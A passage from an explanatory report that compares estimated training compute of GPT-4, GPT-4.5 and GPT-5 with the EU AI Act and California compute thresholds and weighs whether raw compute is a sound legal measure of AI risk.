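The European Union's AI Act uses the lower figure, 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more compute than that. The developer must then test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5.

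President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and about their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. It requires developers to publish safety information about models above the threshold and imposes stricter duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

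The table compares the report's earlier estimates with both thresholds.

| Model | Estimated raw compute | Relative to 10²⁵ FLOP | Relative to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 times | 0.21 times |
| GPT-4.5, from its hardware | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| GPT-4.5, from its test scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 times | 0.64 times |
| GPT-5, likely range | 3.4 to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.4 to 6.3 times | 0.34 to 0.63 times |
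| GPT-5, rough maximum | 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 42 times | 4.2 times |
| A hundred times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 210 times | 21 times |

All three models are probably above the EU threshold, though the low end of GPT-4's range is just under it. GPT-4.5 is probably above 10²⁶, judging by its hardware. OpenAI seems to have trained it in mid-2024, while Biden's order was still in force. GPT-5 is probably below 10²⁶ unless OpenAI trained it on an extraordinary amount of text.

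How a law counts compute could change these results. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold through post-training alone. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a much larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training text, the EU total would be higher than the table shows. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, which gives reasoning models part of their advantage.

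### Is raw compute a useful measure of risk?

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are a good example for critics of these thresholds. If the estimates of training compute are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the more dangerous of the two. OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model, but as a precaution it released GPT-5's reasoning version with the safeguards it reserves for "high" biological and chemical risk.

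A developer could also reach a full hundredfold increase in *effective* compute without crossing the 10²⁶ threshold. The threshold is 4.8 times GPT-4's raw compute, so the developer would need methods 21 times as efficient as GPT-4's. Reaching that efficiency would take 2.8 years from GPT-4 if methods improved threefold a year, or 1.7 years if they improved sixfold a year.

Defenders reply that a compute threshold is only meant as a simple first filter. A developer can calculate the FLOP before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and an inspector can check the figure against records of chips and running time. The filter spares thousands of small developers the cost of safety testing. Someone should look more closely at a model above the threshold, though it isn't necessarily dangerous. Effective compute would track ability better, but it would be a poor legal test because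 a company and a regulator could keep arguing about how to measure it.

The reply works well for the EU, whose lower threshold probably covers both models. Under EU law, a developer can also argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities or number of users. California's definition has no equivalent way to include a small but dangerous model. Wrongly including a model creates some paperwork for its developer, but wrongly excluding one may mean that nobody outside the company examines it. That favours a low threshold, or a second test based on ability.

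Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, and whether regulators should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. To keep catching models of a given ability while methods improve threefold a year, they would have to divide the threshold by three each year. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at GPT-4's release would then have fallen to about 7 × 10²³ by GPT-5's release. To single out the largest models of each year, they would have to raise it as training runs grow.

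Neither figure appears to have changed in 2026. The European Commission can amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions each year from 2027. Companies have begun to separate legal compliance from their own policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

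Congress could still pass a law that overrides California's threshold. According to thezvi, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden a good deal of state law, and thezvi did not consider it clearly better than passing nothing.
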